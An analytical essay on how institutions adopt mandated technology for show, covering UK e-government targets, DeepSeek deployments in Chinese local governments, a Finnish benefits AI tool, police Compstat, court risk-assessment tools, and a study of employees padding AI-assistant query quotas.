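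Some of the services became widely used. By the time of the National Audit Office's *Government on the internet* (2007), about 3.7 million people a year were renewing their car tax online or declaring a vehicle off the road, and 3 million were filing income tax returns. Motorists had to deal with car tax anyway and the online version was simple, so they had a reason to use it. The auditors also noted that departments had found it easier to invest where they could show that a service would save money. But the government had spent around £6 billion on new IT services between 2000 and 2005, and it now considered 951 of its websites surplus and had already marked 551 for closure. Some departments still knew little about who used their sites. The target had produced both useful services and useless websites, and the 97% figure did not distinguish between them.

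### Estimates of failure and the idea of mimicry

A count of failed programmes would help to show whether Britain was typical. The best-known attempt comes from Heeks, in *Most eGovernment-for-Development Projects Fail*, a 2003 paper on developing countries by a researcher at the University of Manchester. *Evaluation of Outcomes/Impacts on Good Governance* (2014), a textbook chapter, quotes his estimates:

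| Outcome | Share | Definition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total failure | 35% | The office never implemented the system, or abandoned it at once |
| Partial failure | 50% | The system missed its major goals, or had significant undesirable outcomes |
| Success | 15% | Most groups involved reached their major goals without significant undesirable outcomes |

These figures are one expert's round-number estimates, and other estimates from those years ran from 60% to 85%. Later writers have made them sound firmer. *Organizational Change Contributions to E-Government Project Transitions* describes them as a survey that "revealed" a failure rate of 85%. The middle category, partial failure, is also very wide. It could include a land registry that goes online and meets all its goals but puts the village letter-writers out of work. *Success and failure of ICT for economic development (ICT4EcD) projects*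 (2025) cites more recent research finding that technology projects for development still fail more often than they succeed, with little change over time. That supports the direction of Heeks's estimate, though not his percentages.

Even a reliable failure rate would be weak evidence of how common symbolic compliance is. Heeks attributes failure to the gap between what a project's designers assumed and the actual conditions, which explains why systems fail when people want them to work. He classes systems that offices dropped as total failures, but an office may keep a ceremonial system for years because it gets credit for having one.

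In *Looking Like a State* (2013), Lant Pritchett, Michael Woolcock and Matt Andrews attribute that kind of survival to isomorphic mimicry. The name combines DiMaggio and Powell's term with one from biology, where a harmless snake may survive because it looks like a venomous one. They argue that governments in poor countries win donor support by adopting the laws, agencies and procedures of states that work well, without gaining the ability to do what those agencies do elsewhere. Failure persists because the resemblance relieves the pressure to improve. They put much of the blame on the environment in which agencies operate. Where outsiders judge an agency by how closely it matches the approved model, one that invents an odd-looking method that works will do worse than one that copies the model and achieves nothing.

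The British indicator was partly like this. A council that answered every query within the hour from a well-kept card index would have scored nothing for it. So a simple way to test a mandate before anyone has complied is to ask whether an office could score well without improving its service, or improve its service and still score badly. An order to "use AI" fails this test because both could happen.

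Some mandated systems change practice. In 1999, Seoul's city government launched OPEN, an online system for tracking applications, as part of a campaign against corruption in permits and approvals. Officials had to record each step in handling an application, and applicants could look up its status and who was dealing with it. This made it harder for officials to delay an application until they were bribed. It is difficult to establish how far bribery fell, because people hide it. But officials could hardly use OPEN just for show, because entering the steps was part of processing an application and applicants with stalled permits had good reason to check them.

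Kim, Kim and Lee (2009) analysed OPEN in terms of coercive, mimetic and normative pressure, and concluded that coercion was the most effective and that strong leadership was crucial. Strong coercion often leads to decoupling, but in Seoul applicants checked on the officials every day. British car tax is a milder example of such checking, because a motorist whose renewal fails will complain.

### DeepSeek in Chinese local government

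The Hangzhou company DeepSeek released its R1 language model in January 2025. R1 performed about as well as the leading American chatbots and had cost much less to train, and others could install it on their own machines. Within weeks, local leaders were telling officials to use it. *Local officials in China told to use DeepSeek AI*, a South China Morning Post report in The Star, reports that Zhengzhou's Communist Party chief, An Wei, urged senior city officials to master models such as DeepSeek and to use AI in analysis, problem-solving and decisions. The city's political research department handed out a training manual. Officials in Laibin, in the south, were told to "proactively embrace and learn new technologies". City governments had promoted AI before, but this was the first time that leaders had urged officials to use a specific model in making decisions.

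These instructions specified a product but hardly any tasks. The analysis, problem-solving and decisions they listed cover most of an official's work, so an official who asked the model one question about one memo had arguably complied.

The timing suggests that some of the pressure came from an event in support of private business on a Monday in February, where President Xi Jinping met entrepreneurs including DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. Local leaders watch such events closely. The next day, Laibin's officials received their instruction and Foshan's party newspaper praised DeepSeek's value for government decisions. The timing doesn't prove the motive, however, and Foshan must have decided to adopt DeepSeek before the meeting, because it had already built it into its online services by then.

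Thome (2025), in *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments*, cites a count by Zhiding, a Chinese technology think tank, that 72 provincial and city governments had fully deployed DeepSeek by early March, less than two months after the release of R1. That is too little time to redesign how a government handles permits or benefits, but enough to connect a chatbot to a website, and much of what Thome describes is of that sort. Guiyang started with a chatbot for questions about city administration, an AI-assisted version of its public hotline and a tool for dispatching emergency services. Beijing's city government offered businesses a round-the-clock advice service and promoted it as an "AI civil servant". An official in Guiyang told a press conference that DeepSeek could help to save lives by recommending first aid, though the city could have had few results by then.

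Shenzhen looks more careful. Its government trained staff in February, told the public that it had tested the model rigorously, and kept human staff available around the clock. The city may have adopted the model sensibly, but its inclusion in the list of 72 does not show that.

The sharpest comments within China came from people with commercial interests. Li, Ruan and Wu, in *DeepSeek在政务服务应用中的问题与对策* ("DeepSeek in government services: problems and remedies"), reported that more than 100 government units had connected to the model. They described a pattern of "you launch, so I launch", in which places copied each other without working out what they needed, and said that a few had exaggerated their achievements in publicity. Some had spent heavily on the model and on computing equipment, then found that it did not fit their systems or that they had few uses for it. In one kind of project, AI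 made parts of the approval process much faster, but the office had to add staff to check its output, and total costs rose. They warned against letting short-term career achievements drive spending.

All three work at a research institute in the same group as a commercial AI service for government enquiries, and they end their article by recommending that service. They therefore had a reason to disparage offices that installed DeepSeek by themselves, but not to put officials off AI altogether, and admitting that some of the publicity was false did not obviously help sales. Their remarks are believable as a sign that copying and exaggeration occurred, but they do not show how many of the 100 units were involved, and the article names none of them.

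A rush like this can also happen without pretence. A cheap and capable model became available to everybody on the same day, so offices with a real use for it would have adopted it at the same time as offices that only wanted to be seen with it. Zhiding counted governments, and Li and colleagues also counted smaller units, but neither figure measures use. To separate the two groups, a researcher would have to return a year later and ask hotline staff how many answers they had taken from the model and how many they had rewritten.

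### The guidelines against "digital formalism"

In October 2025 two central government bodies, the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) and the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency), jointly issued the *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025). Most of the document encourages adoption. It lists thirteen uses for government departments to explore, from drafting documents and answering the public's questions to predicting disasters and assessing policy. It also requires departments to treat the models as support for staff, label the models' output, and collect feedback from users.

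The two agencies then tell departments to guard against "digital formalism" and list what to avoid. The table shows the agencies' list alongside invented examples from a county office and the closest forms of hollow adoption.

| What departments must avoid | In a county office | Closest form of hollow adoption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blind pursuit of technological leadership or new concepts | The county announces the province's "first AI clerk" before finding it a job | Inflated claim |
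| Redundant or ineffective construction | It buys servers for its own model, although the city's model already does the same work | Ceremonial system |
| Building without prior review, or without managing the system afterwards | The contractor leaves, and nobody updates the chatbot when the benefit rules change | Unowned deployment |
| Forced or ineffective use | Every clerk must put ten questions a day to the model | Gaming |
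| Redundant data collection and repeated requests | Village officials fill in a household form again so that the platform has data | None, though it adds work for others |

Few official documents describe hollow adoption in such detail. However, the passage does not define its items, so it is unclear how a department would establish that use was "forced". A county that gives its staff a training target may believe it is following the rest of the guidelines.

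The rule for counties is more concrete. Counties and lower levels should, in principle, use the same models and computing resources as the government above them and not build their own. Provinces may run these centrally and offer them to lower governments, and cities must follow their province's requirements. The agencies cite waste and security, and want to prevent "model silos". The rule also removes an opportunity for symbolic compliance, because a county that may not build a model cannot launch one for show. It can still announce a new application on the province's platform, but that costs less and leaves fewer idle servers.

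The provinces must also keep a single ledger of models, datasets and computing resources, similar to the AI use-case inventories that other governments publish. A shared platform could let a province inspect how much each county uses the model, and Chinese local governments had few other forms of inspection for AI. But the province could also rank counties by usage, and a county near the bottom might then set its staff a query quota, as at least one Chinese firm has done. The guidelines forbid forced use, but they also help to build a system that would make it easy to demand.

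The provincial model may serve a county poorly if the county has an unusual need, such as a local dialect on its hotline. This is Wijen's trade-off between uniform rules, which are easier to enforce, and local versions, which fit better. The words "in principle" leave some room for exceptions, depending on how provinces interpret them.

### An older campaign

Chinese leaders have long complained about formalism, and Xi made it a target of a campaign on officials' conduct that began in 2013. Hillman and Zhao (2026), in *Bureaucratic Avoidance in China's Local Governments*, explain that the term covers shirking, feigned compliance and falsification, and more broadly any official behaviour that puts form above substance and process above outcome. Formalism is close to what organisation scholars call policy-practice decoupling, though party leaders use the word to condemn rather than to describe.

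The AI guidelines invoke two sets of rules from this campaign. One concerns reducing the burden on the lowest levels of government. The other concerns "formalism at the fingertips", a phrase for the apps and chat groups through which superiors made junior officials check in, collect points and post evidence of their work, which could take time away from the work itself. Digital tools had made it easy to demand proof of activity, and officials responded by producing it. The agencies were now extending to AI a remedy designed for earlier software.

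A government that orders AI adoption also has to forbid sham adoption, because the order encourages both. The central government cannot watch thousands of county offices, so it relies on reports, launches and newspaper stories, and these influence officials' careers. Suppose a county leader expects to move to another post in two years. Launching a chatbot this spring earns the leader credit now, and if the system sits idle, a successor pays for it later. The stronger the pressure from above, the more such a leader gains from launching something, whether or not the county has a use for it. Sham adoption wastes money and, more seriously, prevents the central government from telling from the reports which uses work and should be copied.

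Officials can comply symbolically even with an order against symbolic compliance. A county can set up an anti-formalism working group, hold meetings and file a report on how much paperwork it has cut. In fieldwork across six provinces, Hillman and Zhao found that local leaders under heavier discipline, reporting and evaluation adopted formalism to protect themselves, and that the national effort to combat it was making it worse. Their work concerns government in general, not AI, so it supports only a prediction that the lists of forbidden behaviour in the 2025 guidelines will change little. Rules that remove the reward for showing off, or the means to do it, would have a better chance of working, which makes the restriction on counties the most promising part of the guidelines.

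### A Finnish tool that nobody stopped

The reports from China describe what officials announced, and outsiders wrote most of them. In Finland, researchers observed a project from inside for nearly a year and a half. *Shaky Technology, Steady Momentum* (Choroszewicz and Rannisto, 2026) summarises their *Big Data & Society* article, *AI innovation at the boundaries*, about a generative AI tool in a Finnish public body that handles benefit claims. The body's claims specialists work with guidance documents that are scattered, complicated and constantly changing, and the tool was meant to help them find what they needed. The project responded to a real need, unlike one in which an office buys a chatbot because other offices have one.

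The project continued even though the tool's accuracy, precision and consistency stayed below what the team had promised. Choroszewicz and Rannisto identified nine justifications that kept it going. According to *Generative AI projects persist in public administration*, a University of Eastern Finland press release on the study, five concerned the tool itself: efficiency, cost savings, employees' well-being, fairness to citizens, and demand for it. The other four presented speed, bold initiative and experimentation as good in themselves and setbacks as a normal part of progress.

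Some of these arguments worked best together. Faster decisions appealed to managers, a lighter mental load appealed to anyone who cared about the claims specialists, and more equal treatment matched a Nordic idea of what the welfare state is for. A critic who doubted the savings could still find the fairness attractive. Choroszewicz and Rannisto think this combination suited a Nordic welfare state in particular, so a tool with the same faults might need other arguments to stay in use elsewhere.

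As the tool failed to deliver what was promised, the explanations for its failures changed. At first people could check whether its answers were right. Later the team talked more about how specialists phrased their questions, whether they had enough training, how the organisation formatted its documents and whether it was "ready" for AI. Some of this was reasonable, since a language model searches badly organised documents poorly. But it meant that every wrong answer became a reason to change the staff or the paperwork, and none counted as a failure of the tool itself. The specialists had stricter standards and tolerated less error than the innovation team, and the two groups disagreed over who should judge how well the tool was doing.

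The technology made it harder to reach a verdict, because when nobody can explain a system's wrong answer, nobody can rule out that the next adjustment will fix it. The team also expected better models from outside to solve the problem. This was reasonable given how fast language models were improving, but in this project it proved wrong several times. The team could have paused work and tested each new model when it appeared, at much lower cost than keeping the whole project running.

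Officials elsewhere have given similar explanations for the shortcomings of public chatbots. *Engineering Trust, Creating Vulnerability* (2025) uses interviews, observation at information centres and procurement documents to compare Bürokratt, an all-purpose government chatbot in Estonia, with Kringla, a more specialised one in Sweden. When the chatbots fell short of expectations, information officers took on the task of explaining why, and stressed gradual development and future potential. They also began training the systems, which suggests that some of them were trying to bring about the improvement they described.

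The Finnish case is closest to the promise of reform that Meyer and Rowan described, except that the people making the promise were also its main audience. The team worked hard on its tool and apparently believed in it, so it was not keeping a system for show. Nor was this quite an honest failure, since the team treated each problem it recorded as something learned and carried on. A project can therefore absorb money and attention with little effect on the work even though nobody intended to deceive.

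Choroszewicz and Rannisto conclude that the momentum crowded out other options, including a pause. A team could protect itself by deciding what would count as failure before it starts. For instance, it might have claims specialists mark the tool's answers to 200 real questions every three months, without knowing which version produced them, and agree to stop the project if fewer than 190 are right after a year. Who sets the threshold and when matter more than the exact figures, because an innovation team that chooses it after seeing the first results will probably choose one that the tool can pass.

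## Fieldwork in agencies, police forces and courts

The Finnish researchers watched a faulty tool's makers explain each failure, and so learned why the tool survived. Other fieldworkers, mostly in American police departments and criminal courts, have studied staff whose superiors told them to use a data system. These systems are simpler than a language model. Some map crimes, and others add up points for a defendant's age and record. But staff could usually set them aside, as an employee can with an AI assistant, so the researchers could see when they did and ask why.

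### Compstat in three police departments

Compstat began in New York in 1994 under police commissioner William Bratton. Twice a week, senior officers questioned precinct commanders about crime in their areas, using the latest maps and statistics, and a commander who gave poor answers could lose the post. Other departments soon copied the system. Willis, Mastrofski and Weisburd (2007), in *Making Sense of COMPSTAT*, studied three that had implemented it most fully: Lowell in Massachusetts, Minneapolis, and Newark in New Jersey. In 2000 and 2001 their team attended 36 department-wide meetings and eight smaller ones, conducted 70 interviews and surveyed 450 patrol officers.

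The chiefs had adopted Compstat by choice and then imposed it on their commanders. Crime was stable or falling in all three cities beforehand, although the murder rate in Minneapolis had risen and residents of Newark were demanding action. No rigorous study had yet tested whether Compstat reduced crime, but nobody the researchers interviewed doubted that it did. The departments put their effort into learning how New York ran it. Officers from Minneapolis toured New York precincts, and Newark's chief hired two of the system's designers.

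The departments did change in some ways. They had previously reviewed their crime figures once a year, for a report to the FBI, and now had them within about a day. District commanders spent hours preparing for meetings and felt accountable for knowing what was happening in their areas.

In the meetings, commanders had to recite the details of a crime but seldom had to explain why they had chosen a particular response. If a cluster of crimes disappeared from the map, everyone treated the problem as solved. Minneapolis gave its commanders daily crime maps, but the researchers saw only one commander use them often. Many commanders in the other two cities, which had no daily maps, said they could map the crimes in their heads. When a commander in Lowell suggested using the data to decide how many officers each district should get, hardly anyone responded.

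The survey showed how little of this reached the officers on patrol:

| Patrol officers' answers | Lowell | Minneapolis | Newark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reducing violent crime is "very important" to the department's Compstat | 77% | 52% | 82% |
| Holding officers accountable for crime on their beats is "not at all important" to it | 38% | 47% | 44% |
| Their supervisor discusses the meetings never or every few months | 61% | 34% | 42% |

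Minneapolis did the most to build Compstat into daily work. It set a target of cutting crime by 10%, gave officers reminders at roll call, and ordered them to patrol problem areas and enforce the law on minor offences. Yet its officers were the least convinced that fighting crime was central to the programme. The city had also invested most in community policing, which asks officers to build relationships with residents and answer their requests for help. Some officers complained that emergency calls were going unanswered, and representatives of Black residents said that the programme unfairly targeted minorities. Lowell and Newark avoided much of this conflict by keeping Compstat away from ordinary patrol work, and this decoupling protected a service that the public wanted.

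Willis and colleagues conclude that the departments adopted the parts of Compstat that looked impressive and caused little disruption. Poor execution could also explain the results, since commanders got little training in analysis and had no trained analysts to help them. The researchers respond that their colleagues saw similar weaknesses on short visits to 16 other departments, which rules out a local lapse but not a shortage of skills across the profession. Their more telling observation is that the meetings discouraged analysis. A commander who must show a quick response to this week's burglaries has little time to find out what causes them.

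### Resistance from below

In Compstat, the chiefs mostly got the display they wanted. Elsewhere, managers may want staff to actually use a system, but the staff prevent it. Brayne and Christin's *Technologies of Crime Prediction* combines fieldwork in a large urban police department and a midsized criminal court. The police software predicted crime, and the court's software predicted how risky it was to release a defendant. In both places, supporters called the predictions more objective and efficient than human judgement.

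Officers and legal professionals feared that the tools would devalue their skills and help managers watch them. They responded by dragging their feet and obscuring data, which could make a system's records useless. Angèle Christin's earlier *Algorithms in practice* (2017) compared courts with online newsrooms, which use software to track how many people read each article. Christin found similar resistance in both, including gaming the tools and openly criticizing them. Because journalists and lawyers have little else in common, this resistance probably stems from how professionals react to measurement.

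Resistance that comes from fear of surveillance needs a different remedy from symbolic compliance. A ministry that finds a risk score unused might order closer monitoring of staff, which would confirm their fear. Separating the tool from performance reviews would be a better first step. If staff still ignored it, managers could no longer blame fear of surveillance.

### The sentencing tool in Pennsylvania

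Pennsylvania comes close to that test, because its sentencing tool did not monitor judges. In 2010 the state legislature ordered a sentencing commission to develop the tool. Between 2017 and 2019 the commission received more than 100 public submissions, most of them hostile. Critics said the tool would entrench racial bias, and probation officers said it would add to their workload. Commission staff said they had to carry out the law despite the lack of public support. They removed the most disputed features one at a time, and judges began receiving the tool's output in July 2020.

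Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, interviewed 15 judges in five counties, along with probation officers and commission staff. By then the tool could affect a sentence only through a chain of steps:

1. Software adds up points for age, sex, past convictions and similar facts, giving a total between 0 and 18. A defendant under 21 gets five points for age, and one over 49 gets none.
2. If the total is low or high, the words "Additional Information" appear on the judge's sentencing form. Otherwise the form shows "NA". The judge never sees the score.
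3. The judge is supposed to respond by ordering a background report from the probation department.
4. The report is supposed to help the judge identify people who could receive an alternative to the usual sentence.

Only two of the 15 judges regularly consulted the tool, and neither could recall a case in which it had affected whether they ordered a report. Many judges did not know where on the form to look, and one phoned a supervising judge during the interview to check that the tool existed. The judges had settled habits about when to order a report, and none wanted to change them. Nearly half thought the reports unhelpful, since in many counties they contained facts that a judge could learn by talking to the defendant.

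Pruss openly campaigns against this kind of technology, and only 17% of the judges she approached agreed to an interview. But the sample probably overstates use, because some judges declined, saying they knew nothing about the tool. The commission's figures also showed no corresponding change in how often judges ordered reports.

Fear of being replaced explains little of the judges' indifference to the risk tool. Several resented limits on their discretion, but most complied with the state's sentencing guidelines, and more than half wanted to see other information, such as how different sentences affect reoffending. Even among the four who strongly supported risk tools in general, only one regularly looked at this one.

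The system became ceremonial, though nobody seems to have planned it that way. The legislature wanted a tool, the public opposed one, and the commission produced one weak enough to adopt. Pruss points out that the tool satisfies the 2010 mandate while giving the false impression that the state has acted on mass incarceration and racial disparities. The failure began with the mandate, and the judges' behaviour was its last step. An outside review in 2019 missed this because it tested the tool's accuracy and fairness, and based its projections on the assumption that judges would follow the tool.

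### Scores as public justification

A score can also be prominent in a hearing without deciding much. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large American criminal courts, along with lawyers and pretrial officers, and watched 50 hours of proceedings in one of the courts. These judges decide, often in about five minutes, whether to release a defendant before trial. Their tools estimate how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again.

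Most of the hearings that Esthappan watched began with a "ceremonial nod", his term for the judge's announcement that a statistically validated assessment guided the day's decisions. When judges then departed from a score, they usually said "despite" the score and gave a brief reason. Judges, especially elected ones, worried about releasing someone who then hurt somebody, but nobody held them to account for detaining a person who would have been harmless. Esthappan stresses how scores helped to justify harsh decisions, but one judge admitted citing a score to a victim to justify a release that the victim opposed.

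Time pressure increased some judges' reliance on the scores. One judge said he wanted to understand how a tool had reached a high score before agreeing with it, but that when he had rushed into court without preparing, he opened the file and went straight to the number. This kind of use would look good in a log of consultations, but rules requiring human review are meant to prevent it.

Esthappan cites a national survey in which 63% of judges said that they always or often agreed with pretrial scores, and 79% that their decisions were always or often consistent with the recommendations. This seems to conflict with the Pennsylvania findings, but the survey concerned a different decision and different tools. Judges' decisions can also match a tool's recommendations without being influenced by them. If a judge released 80% of defendants and a tool independently recommended release for 80%, they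 would still agree in 68% of cases (64% release and 4% detention). To measure the tool's influence, a researcher has to know what judges would have done without it.

### Kentucky's records

Megan Stevenson used court records from before and after Kentucky made pretrial risk assessment mandatory in 2011 to study the mandate's effects. According to The Intercept (2020), her 2018 study found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months, and rose more among those the tool rated low or moderate risk. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the gain had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said.

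Kentucky's judges evidently responded to the order at first, so the mandate had more than a symbolic effect. A fieldworker visiting in the first few months could accurately have described a successful reform, and one visiting five years later could accurately have described a tool that judges routinely overrode. Esthappan links the decline to fading bureaucratic support for the tool, which fits the theory's emphasis on inspection. The release figures alone cannot confirm this explanation, since judges might also have lost confidence in the scores.

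The records Stevenson used show what judges did, including those who would never agree to an interview, but not what they were thinking. Pruss and Esthappan interviewed judges about their reasons, but the answers may be self-flattering. Seven of Pruss's 15 judges described their own sentencing as better than their colleagues'. Nine said judges dislike being told what to do, but none of the nine thought this applied to them.

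### When ignoring a tool is good judgement

Professionals explain low use by saying that the tool is poor, that they know the case, and that setting the tool aside is part of the job. Sometimes they are clearly right. A judge in Esthappan's study rejected a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack, because the score rested on a long criminal history. The same judge detained a man with a low score who had used an extended magazine, which lets a gun hold more ammunition. The tool did not count weapons. In each case the judge gave a reason that others could dispute.

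In Pennsylvania, ignoring the tool may have spared people time in jail. A background report could take 60 days or more, so a low-risk defendant facing a minor sentence could have spent longer in custody waiting for the report than the case deserved. Probation officers had feared a flood of requests without extra money to handle them, and were relieved when it never came. But few of these judges had rejected the tool after studying it. All but two held some mistaken belief about it, for example that it showed them risk scores.

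Judges' discretion can also do harm. Pruss cites a study of Kentucky in which judges overrode recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, so the tool widened the racial gap in releases. In Virginia, judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score. But following the tool would have lengthened young people's sentences, and judges prevented some of that by departing from it. Brandon Garrett and John Monahan found in *Judging Risk* that Virginia judges used the tool inconsistently, although reformers had praised it as a national model. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) compared Kentucky with Virginia and argue that the effects of such tools depend crucially on how judges use them.

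A better example of useful discretion comes from child protection in Pennsylvania, where an algorithm scores reports of possible neglect. Call screeners assessed each family more broadly and allowed for the algorithm's limits. As a result, they selected Black and white children for investigation at more similar rates than the algorithm alone would have.

If low use reflects judgement, professionals should depart from the tool when they know something relevant that it omits, such as the weapon used. Departures that follow publicity would suggest that they are protecting themselves. Esthappan cites research in which, after police arrested a local defendant on release for a violent crime, judges became more likely to impose harsher conditions on unrelated defendants than the scores suggested, although the arrest revealed nothing about those defendants. A court could check its own records for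 this pattern without asking judges about their motives.

We also learn little about the institution from the professionals' account. A judge may be right to ignore a useless tool while the state continues to present it as reform. Good judgement by staff can even help their employer's symbolic compliance continue, because a bad tool that nobody follows causes no scandal.

### How a ritual becomes real

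Kentucky's practice moved towards its policy and then back. András Tilcsik's *From Ritual to Reality* (2010) describes a lasting shift towards policy at a government agency in a post-communist country. The agency had adopted a formal budgeting procedure for show, while its officials went on dividing up the money in their usual way. New staff later arrived with different ideas about how an agency should work, and the procedure began to govern the budget.

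Edelman's equal-opportunity officers changed their employers' practice in much the same way. Both studies suggest how recoupling can happen. A ceremonial rule stays in force on paper, so nobody has to argue for adopting it again. People who believe in the rule, or whose position depends on it, then arrive and can insist on a procedure their employer already claims to follow. Colleagues who treated it as a formality find it awkward to object, because they would have to admit that the official account was untrue.

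Recruitment is therefore at least as important as training. Willis and colleagues similarly found that American police departments promoted people who had learned their craft on the street, so the commanders who received Compstat's maps had reached their rank without needing them. To make analysis part of the work, departments would have to recruit and promote people differently. The researchers expected this to take decades and compared it with the slow progress of evidence-based medicine.

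The mechanism has limits. Newcomers also learn from their colleagues, and a recruit who hears in the first week that nobody uses the system may never open it. An agency that hires different people is often changing in other ways, so a single case cannot isolate the effect of staffing. The procedure must also be worth using. Some experienced judges in Pennsylvania thought a risk tool might help their younger colleagues, but a new judge who looked for this one would find the same two words on the form and no officer assigned to explain them.

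Recoupling is not always an improvement, either. Minneapolis brought Compstat closest to its officers' daily work and had the most discontent. If a new generation of judges in Pennsylvania had followed their tool faithfully, some low-risk defendants would have waited two months in jail for a report the judge did not need.

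## Usage logs from firms that set AI quotas

An AI assistant stores the time and text of every question, so researchers can see how staff used it without asking them, whereas researchers who study judges have to ask whether a risk score changed their minds. Managers can also set quotas based on these records, as they did at the medical-device company whose staff padded their query counts. Gong and colleagues used the company's logs to find out how staff met the quota and what happened when the company halved it.

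### An order to send 200 queries

The company employs about 9,000 people in 46 branches across China. On 1 March 2025 it gave everyone outside production an assistant that ran on DeepSeek's language models and drew on the company's technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. A salesperson could use it to prepare a customer profile and sales pitch for a hospital visit in about ten minutes, instead of the usual 40 to 60. But few staff tried it in March, and on the 31st the chief executive's office issued its order to send 200 queries a month or face a warning and then a fine.

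In April, 31.2% of staff tried the assistant for the first time, and another 9.1% did so in May. But after three months, about two fifths of the people under the order had still not sent a query. From March to December, 46% of the monthly staff records showed no queries. Some of these people may have been on leave, accepted the fine, or had managers who did not enforce the order, but query logs cannot distinguish these cases.

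Those who did use the assistant rarely went far past the target. They sent about 3% of the month's queries on each working day in the first half of the month, and 7% or 8% on each of the last few days. The work itself probably doesn't explain this rise, since an engineer has about as much reason to look up a competitor's product on the 5th as on the 28th.

*The Double-Edged Sword of Mandatory AI Adoption*, an earlier case note on the same company by Gong, Li and Pu (2026), adds that the order asked for 200 "effective" queries, and that the warning applied only to people who sent fewer than 180. In practice the count included repeated questions and questions about private matters. People who cared only about avoiding the penalty had no reason to go past 180, but employees clustered at 200. Either few of them knew about the lower threshold, or they wanted to be seen meeting the full target.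 The second explanation fits institutional theory better than the economists' account.

### How the researchers identified padding

Gong and colleagues found that 31% of queries were repeated or off-task. They counted a query as repeated only if it exactly matched an earlier one by the same employee in the same month. They used a language model to classify whether queries were work-related, based on the text and the employee's position, branch and department. Three people labelled a random sample of 1,000 queries, and the model's labels mostly matched the majority's (a score of 0.815, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

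The definitions can both overcount and undercount padding. An employee who repeats a question in the hope of a better answer can be counted as padding. But changing one word is enough to avoid being counted as a repeat, and the classifier accepted a single technical term as work-related if it belonged to the employee's field. For example, 200 prompts that each contained only the name of a different heart valve would all have passed. Undercounting is probably more common, since people who pad have a reason to disguise it, so 31% is more likely to be too low than too high.

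### Halving the target

After three months, branches reported that staff found the target time-consuming and hard to reach, and headquarters lowered it to 100. It relied on these complaints and did not check usage figures or the full text of the queries, which it had on file. Meyer and Rowan would have expected a head office to avoid such an inspection.

Headquarters announced the change in a memo rather than a formal notice. Some branches treated it as binding, while others took it as guidance and waited for written confirmation. Of the 42 branches in the study, which left out four very small ones, 19 switched in July, eight switched between August and December, and 15 were still enforcing the old target at the end of the year. The assistant showed staff their running totals but not the target, which they had to learn from their branch.

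Because of this confusion, the researchers could estimate the effect of the lower target by comparing branches that had switched with branches that had not. Suppose the average in one branch falls from 120 queries a month to 85 after it switches. Over the same period, the average in a branch still on the old target falls from 110 to 104, perhaps because of a holiday. The estimated effect of the lower target is then a fall of 29 queries a month, the 35 lost in the first branch minus the 6 it would probably have lost anyway.

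Employees each made an estimated 29 fewer queries per month, a fall of 30%. The study's figure of 90% is the share of these lost queries that were repeated or off-task, about 26 of the 29. If staff had cut back evenly on all queries, only about 9 of the 29 (31%) would have been repeated or off-task. In a separate calculation of proportional changes, repeated and off-task queries fell by about two thirds, while other queries fell by about 7%, which could be chance.

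The size of the effect depends somewhat on how the researchers calculate it.

| Method | All queries | Repeated or off-task | Other work-related | Repeated or off-task share of the fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main estimate | −28.7 | −26.0 | −2.7 | 91% |
| Method that never uses branches that have already switched as a comparison | −31.4 | −26.7 | −4.7 | 85% |
| Leaving out the month in which a branch switched | −25.3 | −24.4 | −0.9 | 97% |
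| Allowing each branch its own trend over time | −32.0 | −23.3 | −8.7 | 73% |

The last row matters because branches chose when to switch. A branch whose personnel office acts on memos promptly may be better run in other ways, and its use of AI might have been changing anyway. Gong and colleagues found that usage followed similar paths in both groups before the switch, and that a branch's size and earlier usage did not predict when it would switch. But branches that eventually switched had averaged 88 queries per person a month beforehand, compared with 67 in those that never did. That gap could be due to chance, though with only 42 branches a statistical test could easily miss a real difference. When the model includes a separate trend for each branch, the estimated loss of work-related queries triples to almost nine a month. Most of the fall still comes from repeated and off-task queries,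 but about three quarters is as defensible an estimate of their share as about 90%.

### Checking the padding model

Under the padding model, halving the target should remove 100 padded queries a month, and no useful ones, from a worker who pads to reach both the old and new targets. The average drop was much smaller, partly because many employees sent no queries under either target. The model fits better for people who sent between 180 and 220 queries in at least one month under the higher target. They cut about 59 queries a month, 39 of them repeated or off-task.

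The classifier had accepted the other 20 as relevant to work. The model can account for them if staff invented work questions to reach the target, but some may have been real uses that the higher target had encouraged. Employees whose totals had never come close to 200 barely changed their overall use, but they sent about 13 fewer repeated or off-task queries a month and 14 more that were relevant to work. Useful queries therefore fell only slightly on average, because this gain partly offset a sizeable loss among people who had been working to the target.

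Queries that earned the top score for work relevance rose by 11.5 per employee a month, and staff more often asked the assistant to produce something, such as a draft, rather than just answer a question. The model does not account for the gain in useful queries because it treats their number as fixed. Perhaps people had more patience for real questions once they had to produce less filler.

The model also predicted that a modest quota could draw in people who had ignored a harsh one. First-time use rose briefly in branches that had just lowered their target. Under the lower target, staff still sent exactly the required 100 queries in 11% of the months in which they used the assistant. But they exceeded the target by more than 10% in 25% of those months, compared with 5% under the old one, and the share of repeated or off-task queries fell from 31% to 18%.

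Even employees who had tried the assistant in March, before anybody ordered them to, cut their use by about 53 queries a month, 38 of which were repeated or off-task. So the order had led some willing users to pad their counts.

### The rise in sales

Gong and colleagues could see individual results only for sales staff, just over 500 people in eight branches. Their monthly sales rose by about 7% when the target fell. The plausible range is 1% to 14%, and leaving out any one branch changes the estimate little.

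The time salespeople saved by padding their usage less is unlikely to explain the whole increase in sales. They sent about 28 fewer repeated or off-task queries a month. If each took three minutes to invent, that would save less than an hour and a half, or under 1% of a working month. The study's correlations also suggest a small effect. Each repeated or off-task query was associated with 0.025% lower sales, so sending 28 fewer would predict a rise of about 0.7%, a tenth of the estimated increase.

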